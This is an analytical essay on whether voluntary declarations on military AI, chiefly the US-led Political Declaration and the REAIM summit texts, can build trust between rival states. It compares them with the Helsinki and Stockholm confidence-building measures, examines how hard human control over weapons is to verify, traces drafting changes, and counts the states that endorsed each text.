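# Non-binding declarations on military AI as confidence-building measures

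## Confidence-building measures and why human control is hard to see

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps states take to inform, notify or restrain one another, so that they fear and misjudge each other less without having to cut weapons. Since 2023, governments have tried something similar for military artificial intelligence (AI) through voluntary promises. The best known are in the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Others came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began. Many of these promises concern the role people will play when a weapon fires.

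Two rival states may each promise that their own people decide when their weapons fire, but neither can look inside the other's drones, control rooms or code. Each has a reason to worry, because a force that lets computers choose targets can shoot sooner. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American version of the promise is that humans must keep full responsibility for lethal decisions. A rival that hears this learns Washington's public position but still does not know what American crews do.

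### The basic terms

Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the standard UN definition of confidence-building measures (CBMs) as planned procedures to prevent hostilities and escalation, lower military tension and build mutual trust. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) divides them into actions to take, such as sharing information, and actions to avoid. The think tank CNAS (2021) uses an older list of four types: communication, access for inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for forces that meet, and limits on readiness and operations. CNAS distinguishes these from arms control, in which states give up particular weapons or uses of them.

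A non-binding declaration is a text that governments support politically but that creates no duty under international law. A government endorses it by publicly stating its support instead of signing and ratifying it. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) state that endorsing the declaration neither adds to nor changes a state's legal obligations. (Steene helped to develop the declaration.) Steene and Jenks do expect endorsers to put its measures into practice, but as a political matter.

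Verification means that outsiders use agreed methods to check whether a state does what it promised. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann gives the usual reason for wanting it. If one party to an arms treaty secretly keeps its weapons, it could attack an honest party with fatal effect, and fear of this pushes even honest parties to cheat.

A state can keep its promise in full without reassuring its rival, because the rival may not believe it. Worse, the rival may believe a false promise. Verification bases the rival's belief on evidence of what the state has done, while a confidence-building measure (CBM) without verification has to influence that belief in some other way. Puscas reproduces a useful test from a UN expert group on outer space, which suggested in 2013 asking who could confirm that a state had carried out a measure and what the state would have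 to demonstrate. Both questions were easy to answer for the first European CBMs.

### What Helsinki and Stockholm let states see

The idea entered diplomatic language when the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) adopted *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975). According to the OSCE, the conference's successor, the act's military provisions arose from the fear that a large exercise could turn into a surprise attack. The participants agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead and to state their purpose, area, approximate dates and the forces taking part. The arrangement was modest and voluntary. Hosts chose whether to invite observers and on what terms, and the Soviet Union was expected to give notice only of manoeuvres in a strip 250 kilometres deep along its European borders.

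Eleven years later the same 35 states went much further in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). According to a later introduction by the U.S. Department of State, the first eighteen months of talks were largely spent on a dispute between the Soviet side, which wanted a mostly declaratory agreement, and NATO, which wanted concrete measures. NATO got most of what it wanted. The notice period rose to 42 days for activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and hosts now had to invite observers to exercises above 17,000 troops. Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and could not refuse unless it had already accepted three inspections that year. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours in the area, on the ground or in the air, with their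 own maps, cameras and binoculars. *Europe Security Pact Approved*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Moscow had never before accepted automatic on-site inspection of its conventional forces. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, writes that reports from 18 inspections suggest a general will to follow the rules, though he also heard rumours that some hosts or inspectors had not kept to their spirit.

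These measures were only "politically binding", which shows that a text without legal force can provide for real verification. Inspectors had no right to enter military vehicles or aircraft, a limit that matters a good deal for AI. They did not need to enter them, because everything the participants had promised concerned the size, place and timing of troop movements, which a person with binoculars could observe from a helicopter.

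Interest in confidence-building measures has returned. The UN Secretary-General has asked his disarmament advisory board to reflect on them during 2026 and 2027, according to UNIDIR (2026). In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) argues that states should adapt the Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm Document, to military AI. But a promise about human control concerns what happens inside the vehicle, which is hard to see from outside.

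### Forms of human control

The exact promise a government has made also matters, because "people decide" can describe at least three arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the terms used in the US military's directive on autonomy in weapons.

A person may approve each strike, in which case the weapon engages only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Soldiers and lawyers call this having a human "in the loop". This category includes guided missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch.

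A human may instead be "on the loop", meaning that the weapon finds and engages targets on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. Ships and vehicles have carried defences of this kind against incoming missiles for years. The International Committee of the Red Cross reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

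People may instead set limits beforehand by choosing the kind of target, the area and the duration, then release the weapon and leave the rest to it. If nobody supervises it after that, the American term is "human out of the loop", which sounds like no human control. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, argues that there is still human control because someone decided to activate the weapon, knowing that it might attack. That decision may be a broad, policy-like one that software then applies to individual targets. According to the ICRC's 2026 paper, the commander cannot know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when, and so has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful.

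The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC examined what type and degree of human control is needed in practice (SIPRI, 2020). Governments have not even agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not require manual control of the weapon. Two rivals could therefore both truthfully say that humans decide, even if their forces operate quite differently.

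### How control disappears from view

About 40 countries have armed drones, by Altmann's count. An inspector could recognise one by its bomb bay or the attachment points under its wings, but could not tell from the hardware whether it attacks on an operator's command or under the control of its own computer, because only the control software differs. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy might be "just a setting" on an otherwise remotely operated weapon, and he contrasts this with uranium enrichment, which needs halls of centrifuges.

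Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive, and the trade magazine FlightGlobal quotes the view that sharing a machine's code without giving away its technical details is difficult, if not impossible. Even if an owner allowed an inspection, technicians could load a different version after the inspectors left, perhaps the same night. The findings of an inspection under the Stockholm rules stayed valid for longer, because an army in barracks needs time to put 13,000 troops in the field. Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack autonomously. Even a government that really does keep an approval step therefore has no good way to prove it.

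Even when the approval step exists and stays switched on, the operator may not exercise judgment. An operator who sees a box around a vehicle on a screen and presses a button may have studied the image, or may have pressed the same button forty times that day and no longer look. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without judging it for oneself, and Steene and Jenks describe operators who concur with a system "reflexively or thoughtlessly". The Political Declaration calls for training against it. Careful and unthinking approvals look alike from outside, and largely from inside too, since both leave a log entry with a person's name on it. CNAS adds that operators have sometimes misunderstood the automated systems they were running, which led to accidents, and that a foreign observer would be much worse placed to understand them.

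The logs might still provide some evidence, such as how many seconds each approval took, but states keep them secret. Altmann writes that armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. A June 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require records of target selection, decision logic and operator actions that are good enough for a review after an engagement. A rival would want to see roughly the same records, but their purpose under the bill is to test compliance with American requirements. The Political Declaration likewise calls for a state's "relevant defense personnel" to be able to audit how a military AI system was developed. Steene and Jenks explain that it gives no such role to people outside that state's defence establishment.

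Secrecy extends to whether the weapons exist at all. Senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the US Congress's own Congressional Research Service, reports only that the Pentagon is "not publicly known" to put leading commercial AI models into such weapons.

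There is a partial way out, which Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, first put forward and Altmann has since developed. It gives up on inspecting weapons in advance and checks attacks afterwards:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. The drone separately records each weapon release. Both records stay with the state that owns them.
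2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record and from which nobody can reconstruct the contents.
3. The station sends its code to the drone straight after the attack, which shows that a communication link existed. The station's time stamp must be the earlier of the two.
4. An international body collects the codes. Months later, when the data no longer matter to the fighting, it picks some attacks, at random or because of a doubt, and asks for the full records. If these yield the same codes, nobody has changed them since.

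Altmann thinks the scheme is cheap and technically undemanding, and suggests that rivals could use it as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. It would be a large improvement on promises alone. He also says that ways of cheating still need systematic study. A matching code proves that a record is unaltered, but the state could have staged the recording. Video of an operator's hand on a control would not show whether the operator was thinking. The scheme also depends on states agreeing to hand over their combat footage. Altmann says it is unknown whether they will, and he sees political will as the main problem, because governments would first have to accept that a ban on autonomous weapons serves their own security.

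### A drone strike, seen from outside

In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn recounts that the head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. The report's wording is also ambiguous, since "remotely" could suggest that a human operator was controlling the drone.

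An observer of a similar strike might have good sensors and some wreckage but no access to the attacker's records. Most of the clues below come from Kallenborn's account of drone forensics.

| What the observer has | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hit on a vehicle, with time and place | The weapon can reach and strike such a target | Who or what selected it |
| A reaction within a fraction of a second | Software chose the moment | Whether a person was supervising, or had set limits beforehand |
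| A reaction after half a minute | A person had time to decide | Whether anyone did, since software can also wait |
| Hundreds of drones attacking together | Operators were not steering each one | Whether people had programmed fixed routes in advance |
| Wreckage with no means of receiving commands | Nobody could approve or stop the strike after launch | What the crew chose before launch |
| Wreckage with a working receiver | A person could have been in control | Whether anyone used the link |

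Kallenborn also argues that a drone without a specialised AI chip very probably lacks autonomy. That seems too strong for simple weapons. The ICRC points out that an autonomous weapon need not use AI, and it counts mines as autonomous weapons. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, which would leave investigators with less evidence than is assumed in the table.

With luck, outside evidence can show that no person approved a particular strike, but it can hardly ever show that a person did, and it cannot show how good that person's judgment was. Limits set beforehand are somewhat easier to check, because a rival can watch over many months whether a weapon ever acts outside a declared area. CNAS makes the general point that outsiders can observe a system's behaviour even when they cannot read its code.

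A state must decide how far to believe a rival's promise of human control, largely without seeing that control. How much trust can such promises build between rivals without verification, and what could a government publish, exchange or do to give a sceptical rival reason to believe them?

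## What the Political Declaration asks of states

The final, November 2023 version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long. It has a preamble, ten measures lettered A to J, six undertakings and a closing paragraph on what "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" mean. Every measure opens with "States should". The undertakings open with "the endorsing States will", and the first is to implement the measures. Endorsing states therefore make a political commitment to carry out measures such as testing, rather than only agreeing with them in principle.

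The promise covers a wide range of software. According to Steene and Jenks, "military AI capabilities" include weapons, systems that help commanders decide, and software for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped draft the declaration, and the two wrote their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary to promote it. The commentary is therefore good evidence of what the American drafters meant, but weak evidence of whether the measures work. Other endorsers may read the text differently.

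### The ten measures

Under paragraph A, a state's military organisations adopt the declaration's principles and put them into practice. Under paragraph B, states take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that their forces use AI lawfully. Legal reviews are only one option, and Steene and Jenks also mention training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations. Paragraph B also covers using AI to protect civilians better, but states need only "consider" how to do so.

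Under paragraph C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications", but not their use, which Steene and Jenks assign to paragraphs B, E and G. A minister could therefore approve a weapon for deployment but have no say in where troops fire it. Steene and Jenks's example of good practice is the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires one senior review before formal development and another before fielding, with some exceptions. Other endorsers can satisfy paragraph C with much less. Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 update at the Pentagon, called the US reviews "a huge bureaucratic lift", according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* (2024).

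Paragraph D covers only "unintended" bias, because designers want some biases. Steene and Jenks imagine a program that screens officers for promotion and deliberately favours air defence specialists or people who speak foreign languages. States promise only to minimise unintended bias because nobody could eliminate it. Under paragraph E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using AI, which in a war includes obeying the law of armed conflict.

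Paragraphs F to I deal with engineering and training. A state's own defence staff should be able to audit how a system was developed (F). People who use a system, or approve its use, should know its limits well enough to judge when to use it and to resist automation bias (G). Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses (H), and engineers should test it within those uses throughout its life (I). Testers need the definition in H to judge whether a system works. If a system keeps learning after delivery, the state should also ensure that its critical safety features have not degraded.

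Paragraph J concerns safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Some safeguards work without human control because software reacts much faster than a person. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong.

### Who decides what is appropriate

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures and ten times in the whole text. Steene and Jenks sensibly defend the word on the grounds that one sentence has to cover both a system that could cause a payroll error and one that could misdirect a missile, and testing should be more rigorous where a failure could do more damage. They defend "relevant personnel" in a similar way, since only some people are involved with a given system.

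This seems well drafted, but the declaration contains no scale for matching tests to risks and does not name anyone outside the state to judge whether they match. One air force could run ten trials of a drone and another could run ten thousand, and both could call their testing appropriate.

The Declaration also leaves "high-consequence" undefined. Its only guidance is that the term covers systems "including, but not limited to, such weapon systems", but there are no weapon systems earlier in the text for "such" to refer to. The phrase might mean every weapon that uses AI, or only weapons whose use would have grave consequences. A government that took the narrower view could exempt a small armed drone from senior review without admitting to any breach.

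Paragraph F uses the words "transparent" and "auditable" only in relation to a state's own defence personnel. This excludes rival states, and it would also exclude the state's own courts and journalists.

Only the second undertaking asks endorsers to be open with outsiders. It has them make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". It sets no deadline, format or minimum content, so a one-page notice that the ministry has adopted the principles would arguably be enough. Yet the US summary quoted by DefenseScoop presents the declaration as a way to increase transparency and communication and reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict, which are the aims of a confidence-building measure. Endorsers also promise to continue discussions among themselves, but with everyone else they promise only to promote the measures.

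### What an outsider could see

The table shows who could confirm that a state had carried out each measure, following the UN experts' test. "Breach" here means a broken political promise. The last row covers the undertaking on information.

| What endorsers promise | What an outsider could observe | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A. Military organisations adopt and implement the principles | Orders and policies, if the state publishes them | No military body adopts them; a policy that stays on paper is harder to classify |
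| B. Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use lawful | Published review procedures; strikes that look unlawful | No steps at all; one unlawful strike would not prove this |
| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Rules naming the officials, but seldom their decisions | Troops receive such a system without senior oversight, provided the state agrees that it was high-consequence |
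| D. Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Perhaps a pattern of errors across many strikes | Nobody looks for bias; some remaining bias is no breach |
| E. Relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | Accidents and plainly reckless use | Gross carelessness; the text draws no line for anything milder |
| F. The state's own defence personnel can audit development | Perhaps contracts that oblige suppliers to hand over documentation | The state's auditors cannot get the records or cannot understand them |
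| G. Training for people who use a system or approve its use | Course outlines and exercises, but not what an operator understands | An untrained operator or commander |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses, and designs that fit them | A use far from the published purpose, if there is one | A system in service with no defined use; the owner can also rewrite the definition |
| I. Appropriate and rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Trials on open ranges, but not the pass mark or the results | No tests, or no check on safety features as a system keeps learning |
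| J. Appropriate safeguards against failure | A runaway weapon that nobody stops | No safeguard of any kind; a missing off switch might not be enough, because deactivation is only an example |
| Publicity for the commitment and appropriate information on implementation | The statement itself and whatever else the state publishes | Complete silence, perhaps |

A state that kept all ten promises perfectly would give a rival little to observe except the documents it chose to release. Outsiders would otherwise learn mostly from disasters. A long run without accidents would be some evidence that the state had kept its promises, but luck or light use of military AI could also explain it.

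A breach is easiest to define when a state does nothing at all, but few serious armed forces buy a weapon without testing it or training anyone to use it. A force is more likely to test too little because it is in a hurry, and that is harder to define as a breach. The declaration gives a rival no standard for judging it, even if the rival somehow obtained the test reports.

### Human control in the text

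The word "human" occurs three times in the November text. The definitions use it twice, describing AI as doing tasks that would otherwise need "human intelligence" and an autonomous system as running without "further human intervention after activation". The preamble uses it once, in stating that military use of AI needs to be accountable, including through use within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

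A chain of command makes someone answerable for what a weapon does, but it does not require anyone to approve the target. Paragraph G comes closer to requiring this, since it concerns people making "context-informed judgments", but these are judgments about using the system. A commander who releases a weapon into an area and leaves it to find targets has therefore made such a judgment.

Suppose an air force buys drones that choose their own targets inside a set area, without anyone approving individual strikes. Lawyers review the drones, senior officials approve them and engineers test them thoroughly. A trained commander picks the area and answers for the result, and the crew can recall the drones if they malfunction. This air force could keep every promise in the declaration as worded, even though a rival might fear such drones. The text is compatible with all three forms of human control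 described in the previous section.

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has tried to be more direct than the Political Declaration, with a draft that uses the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that most states endorsed the phrase in 2025. The United States accepted that control and judgment were useful guides but denied that existing law requires them, while India and Israel had reservations about the term. The phrase is also flexible, because the control needed depends on the context, but it does make human control a subject of the text.

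### From the February draft to the November text

The United States unveiled a first version on 16 February 2023, at the REAIM summit in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its twelve measures. By late October the United States had announced no endorsers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that US officials then revised the text to win wider support.

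| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | Military organisations "adopt and implement these principles" |
| Law | "Effective steps" so that forces "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps"; no "only"; a new sentence on protecting civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over decisions on their use | Nothing |
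| Senior oversight | "All" systems with high-consequence applications | No "all"; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" |
| Care | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgment |
| Auditing | "Auditable" methods and documents, with no auditor named | "Transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
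| Training | Enough for context-informed judgments | The same, plus automation bias |
| Defined uses | Explicit and well-defined | No change |
| Testing | A monitoring process for systems that keep learning | Monitoring becomes one possible process |
| Safeguards | Designers build in the ability to deactivate a system | Deactivation becomes an example |
| Further talks | Includes how to apply the practices to exports | Moved to the undertakings; no mention of exports |

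Some of these edits hardly matter. "Proactive steps" is the wording of NATO's AI principles, as Steene and Jenks show, while "deliberate steps" came from the Pentagon's. The preamble also changed slightly. The measures applied "across the life cycle" of a system in the February text published by the U.S. State Department, and "at relevant stages" of it in the November text.

The other edits mostly made breaches harder to establish. They removed the word "publish", so outsiders can no longer test compliance by checking whether a government has published its principles. They also removed "all" and "only", which would have let a critic prove a breach with a single counterexample. Under the February draft, a weapon without an off switch would have been an obvious problem, but its owner can now point to some other safeguard.

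*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024) presents the changes from the February draft, apart from the nuclear clause, as minor or beneficial. Depp, a researcher at CNAS, counts paragraph F as a gain because developers' methods must now be transparent as well as auditable. It is a gain for the state's own auditors but a loss for everyone else, because the February draft left open who the auditor might be. The commitment to further discussions remains among the undertakings, missing only the part about exports, although Depp writes that it disappeared.

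He attributes the removal of the nuclear clause to states that thought constraining nuclear weapons would legitimise them. Neither he nor Steene and Jenks explain why "appropriate levels of human judgment" was dropped, though the Pentagon keeps the phrase in its own directive. The phrase was always weak because it leaves each state to decide what level is appropriate. Still, a rival could have cited it to ask an endorser what level of judgment its crews exercised, and the November text provides no basis for that question.

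The final text also improves on the draft by addressing automation bias, a real danger that the draft had left out. The promise to release information on implementation also seems to be new, since Inside Unmanned Systems describes the February endorsers' duties as committing publicly, applying the practices and promoting them. Washington therefore replaced a definite duty to publish principles with a broader but vaguer duty to publish something about what states have done.

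### Who endorsed it

If the revision was meant to attract more endorsements, it worked. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Steene and Jenks. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* puts the number at 31. A 13 November release from the U.S. State Department (2023), which has the same title as the declaration, lists 45 governments besides the United States. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reports 47 states later that month.

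The number of endorsing states then grew more slowly. Horowitz counted 51 on 9 January 2024, including the United States. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 in March, when the endorsers held their first plenary. Palayer and Bruun give 58 for the end of December 2024, the last firm figure. The United States seems to have lost some interest in this kind of diplomacy since then. Horowitz's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes both the United States and China as less engaged at a recent summit.

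More than half of the endorsers in March 2024 were European, according to Depp, but the official list from November 2023 also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Türkiye, Morocco, Liberia, Malawi and Libya. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) reports that Ukraine, Israel, New Zealand, Panama and Ethiopia joined later. Ukraine and Israel have confirmed their endorsement in submissions to the United Nations.

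China is not an endorser, although some reposted lists include it. The State Department's list does not, and Horowitz acknowledged in January 2024 that neither China nor Russia was taking part. The mistake probably arose because China joined a separate "call to action" at the summit where Washington unveiled its draft, and signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in the same week that Harris announced the first endorsers. In March 2024 Depp also listed India and Pakistan among the nuclear-armed states that had not endorsed the declaration, and Norway among the American allies that had not.

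Endorsers do not all stress the same parts of the declaration. In its UN submission, Israel set out what it called some of the more basic and commonly shared principles. It repeated, almost word for word, the passages on legal reviews, appropriate care, senior oversight and the human chain of command, but left out those on bias, auditing, training, defined uses, testing and safeguards. The omissions are not a refusal of those measures, since Israel endorsed the whole text and offered only a selection. But a rival could not learn from the submission whether Israeli forces can switch off a malfunctioning system.

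### The dispute over flexible wording

The United States wanted to set standards for military AI without prohibiting its use, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). A non-binding text leaves armed forces free to adapt as the technology changes, and it fits the US government's view that existing law already covers AI. Vergun reports that Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, argued that the declaration gives states a basis for common understanding and a community for exchanging good practice. Steene and Jenks call the declaration "only a first step".

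The slow progress of UN talks helps the case for the declaration. The UN expert group works by consensus, and Palayer and Bruun recount that after more than a decade of UN talks, states still had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The declaration went from a draft with no announced supporters to 46 endorsers in nine months.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, thinks the United States achieved this speed by leaving out everything that matters. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023), the coalition objects that the February draft bans no weapons, not even those that people cannot meaningfully control or those that target people. It also objects that the draft doesn't limit where, for how long or with how much force such weapons may operate. The coalition adds that the United States had gone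 further at the UN, where it and five allies had proposed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

The comparison with the American proposals at the UN is less damaging than it looks, because those proposals restated what existing law requires, and paragraph B already has states take steps to obey that law. But the main objection holds, and it applies more strongly to the November text, which dropped the draft's reference to human judgment. The declaration prohibits no type of weapon that the law does not already forbid.

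The declaration does rule out some conduct, such as fielding an untested weapon with an untrained crew. Depp worries that an agreement among states that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm", with little effect on anyone's behaviour. This may underestimate the declaration's usefulness to smaller endorsers that have no military AI policy of their own and could use its ten measures as a checklist.

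The declaration rules out conduct, such as skipped tests and poor training, that only the system's owner can see, so a rival cannot observe whether a state is complying. A ban on weapons without human control, which the Stop Killer Robots coalition wants, would have the same problem. The coalition's other proposal, to limit the area and duration of an autonomous weapon's operation, would give a rival something to observe.

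## What the REAIM summits produced and who endorsed it

The first REAIM summit, in The Hague, produced its own text and was also where the United States unveiled its draft declaration. Later summits in Seoul and A Coruña each produced another text, and both of these call for confidence-building measures by name. Over the three years of these summits, the number of endorsers fell, and first China and then the United States dropped out.

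### How a summit works

One government hosts each summit, usually with co-hosts. South Korea and the Netherlands ran the first together, and Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) names Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as their partners in Seoul. The summits are open to every state except Russia, which the hosts have not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Companies, universities, campaigners and international organisations also attend. Diplomats call this a "1.5-track" meeting, between official talks (track 1) and unofficial talks among experts (track 2).

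The Seoul summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a ministerial roundtable with representatives of over 90 states, as well as three keynote panels and 47 smaller sessions. Attendance at A Coruña was lower. *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), in Revista Española de Defensa, reports over 1,000 people from some 85 delegations.

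Preparations start well before each summit. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has advised all three host governments and designed and ran a round of regional consultations in 2025 (UNIDIR, 2026). According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, ministers at A Coruña were scheduled to finalise the text on the second day, before a closing session to announce which states had endorsed it.

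No single state can veto a REAIM summit text. China objected to a sentence on nuclear weapons in the Seoul text, but 61 other governments endorsed the text with that sentence included. In the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which works by consensus, one objection could have blocked it. States can also endorse a text after the summit ends, as ten did with the A Coruña text.

Companies come to the summits to sell as well as to take part in the discussions. Korean firms filled the lobby of the Seoul venue with demonstrations, which the foreign ministry describes as a chance to promote their products to visitors from around the world. At A Coruña, the state-owned company Navantia showed a digital system for warships. There is still good reason to include companies, because governments depend on the civilian economy for most of the technology. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office used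 the A Coruña summit to launch voluntary guidelines for companies, after a closed-door meeting with industry representatives. Researchers advise the hosts and lead many of the sessions, and a commission of researchers wrote a long report for the third summit.

### The three texts

REAIM (2023) published the Call to Action as 25 short points, many of them about what the endorsers "recognise" or "see a need" for. The endorsers make a firmer commitment on human responsibility, saying they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. They also stress "human oversight" and note that people have limited time and capacity for it. The text contains no reference to confidence-building measures. The endorsers do promote exchanges of good practice "to increase the mutual comprehension of states' national frameworks and policies", and invite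 states to develop such frameworks. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged the text an important first step but "framed very broadly".

The second text, the Blueprint for Action from REAIM (2024), has 20 paragraphs and goes further on all three subjects. On responsibility, it says that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". It also calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". None of the three texts comes closer to a commitment to human control over weapons in general. A separate paragraph covers human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint also mentions confidence-building measures for the first time, in a paragraph where states "encourage" their development, along with exchanges of information and consultations on good practice, but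 that paragraph names no specific measures.

Just Security found that the Blueprint gave little detail on how states should put it into practice, and writes that the organisers of the third summit agreed. They devoted the next text, the Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), to implementation. It has 28 paragraphs and is by far the most practical of the three texts. It covers training before a system enters service, audit trails, incident reports, "digital forensics" and after-action reviews. It also suggests that each defence ministry name a responsible official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. A foreign government could easily check whether a ministry had done this.

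The Pathways repeats the point about machines in more legal language, saying that "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)" bear legal and ethical responsibility for omissions as well as actions. It is weaker on control. It says that AI systems that help people decide "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but a drone that picks its own target is not helping anyone decide, so this sentence seems not to cover the weapons that a rival would fear most. The next sentence concerns human involvement in general, so it could cover them, but it requires only that the degree of involvement be "appropriate" to the context, the function, the operators' fatigue and several other factors. The Pathways also omits the Blueprint's phrase about control over the use of force and its paragraph on nuclear weapons.

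Spain's chief of defence staff, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, went further than the text in his opening-day speech, calling the "human in the loop" "a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement" for Spain's forces. That phrase normally means a person approves each strike, but he used it right after saying that individuals must always remain accountable for what a system does, a requirement compatible with much looser control. A foreign officer who read the speech could not be sure which standard he meant.

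The Pathways is at its best on confidence-building. Where the Blueprint had only the general term, it gives states four things to do, voluntarily and "as appropriate", to reduce misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation:

- share information on national policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review and risk assessment, "where consistent with national security";
- hold joint seminars, table-top exercises and workshops, and exchange lessons learned;
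- explore visits or exchanges "related to facilities or centres of excellence";
- consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

Visits come closest to what the Helsinki and Stockholm documents offered, but a visitor to a centre of excellence will probably see classrooms and laboratories, not the control software of a drone. The crisis arrangement would let a government call a drone's owner after a strange attack and ask what happened. The answer might be a lie, but it would arrive before anyone retaliated, and the caller could compare it with what the owner did next.

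All of this is worded more weakly than the Political Declaration's "will implement". In the Blueprint and the Pathways, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders", including companies and universities as well as states, to take the steps that follow. A government that endorses the Pathways is therefore inviting both itself and others to share information. If it shares nothing, critics can fairly call it inconsistent, but they will struggle to identify a broken promise. The text also does not ask anyone to report on what they have done.

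### Who endorsed, and who stopped

| Summit | States represented | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Roughly 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | About 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

China is on the Government of the Netherlands' (2023) official list of countries that endorsed the 2023 text, although press reports disagree about its position. Lee's Reuters story from Seoul, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, also reports that China endorsed the 2023 text, but declined the 2024 one. A later Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), groups the first two summits together and says that around 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a blueprint.

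That list has 57 names, although the Dutch foreign minister spoke of more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023). The attendance figure for The Hague is an estimate based on Courthouse News's count of twenty nations that attended but had not signed by the end.

The number of states endorsing the A Coruña declaration rose after the summit. Reuters counted 35 endorsers on the day, out of 85 states attending. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives 40 by 26 February, and the later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. That is about half of those attending, compared with nearly two thirds in Seoul.

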